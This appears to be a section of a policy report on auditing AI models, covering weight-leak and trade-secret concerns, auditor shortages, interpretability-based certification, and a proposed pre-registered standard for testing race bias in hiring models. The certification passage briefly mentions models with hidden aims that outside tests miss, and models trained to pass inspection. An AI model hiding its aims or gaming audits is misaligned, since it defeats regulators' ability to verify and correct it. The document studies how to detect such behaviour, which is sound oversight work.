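Developers worry that weights could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest remote analysis on the developer's servers, secure rooms, and legal duties of confidentiality like those in other industries. Remote access doesn't remove the risk of theft, because weights could still be stolen through an insecure interface.

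A related objection is that access could expose trade secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Courts already issue orders that limit who may see secret material. Publication is a harder problem, because readers have to trust an auditor's conclusion when the auditor can't publish the evidence, as with METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

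Cost and the shortage of skilled auditors are harder problems. A regulator could limit the cost by reserving white-box audits for cases where the stakes are high or outside tests have found something odd, which fits Casper and colleagues' view that access should increase with the scrutiny required. But few people can do this work well, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Courts can appoint their own experts, and agencies could share a small team of specialists, but neither would help much if several large cases came at once.

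### Whether certificates should depend on interpretability

Seth and Sankarapu argue that outside tests can't verify that a model has no hidden aim. If they are right, interpretability might be the natural basis for certification. It is the only kind of evidence that might reveal an aim the model never acts on, and requiring it would give developers a reason to build models that are easier to inspect.

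A certificate can be no more reliable than the method behind it. Lan and colleagues support using interpretability in safety-critical fields, but point out that the people who would rely on its findings can't yet certify them as valid. If a search misses a model's hidden aims, a regulator might approve a dangerous model with more confidence than if nobody had looked. Developers could also learn to train models that pass the inspection.

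A regulator could instead require developers to allow internal examination and report the results, without making approval depend on a clean result. It could also certify narrower claims. An auditor today could support the claim that "changing the applicant's race altered fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, and we found no sign that the model used race in another way," but not the claim that "this model is unbiased."

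### What a usable standard would contain

Consider a regulator that wants to know whether race affects a hiring model's decisions. A usable standard would require the auditor to do the following:

1. **Fix the method in advance.** The regulator sets the question, and the auditor files the texts, layers, settings and pass mark before seeing any results. The plan covers the version of the model in use.
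2. **Report error rates.** The auditor first tries the method on models with and without planted biases, trained in several ways. The people running the method don't know which are which.
3. **Compare with a baseline.** The auditor repeats the analysis with scrambled labels and on a random model, and compares the result with what black-box tests alone would have found.
4. **Check causation.** The auditor removes the suspected direction and reruns the matched résumés.
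5. **Bring in a second analyst.** Another team works from the same question without seeing the first team's results.
6. **Disclose everything tried.** The report lists failed and abandoned analyses, and says what access the auditor had.

The causal check should be compared with a baseline in which the auditor removes a random direction of the same size. Suppose changing the name changes 90 of 1,000 decisions before the edit and 10 after it. If the random edit cuts the number to 15, the original edit may have worked mostly by disrupting the model. If the random edit leaves it at 88, the auditor has a much better case that race was the cause.

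Disclosure matters because an analyst who tries enough settings will eventually find an apparent effect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A regulator who sees only the successful attempt can't tell whether it is a false alarm. One way to set the standard for acceptance would be Mahale's rule, under which a provider can file a claim only if most defensible analyses support it.

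The standard should also require auditors to state that their error rates were measured on planted biases, and to retest their methods as new models appear.

No standards body or government institute appears to have drafted a standard like this. ISO's auditing guidelines cover evidence in general. Casper and colleagues cite a principle published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an explanation should correctly reflect how a system reached its output. The principle doesn't include a procedure or a pass mark for auditors. Lan and colleagues have proposed the nearest thing to a draft. They want it to develop as reporting rules for gene-expression experiments did in biology, from what researchers agree others need to check a result. They advise against adopting or trusting any such system until people have tested and refined it in practice.
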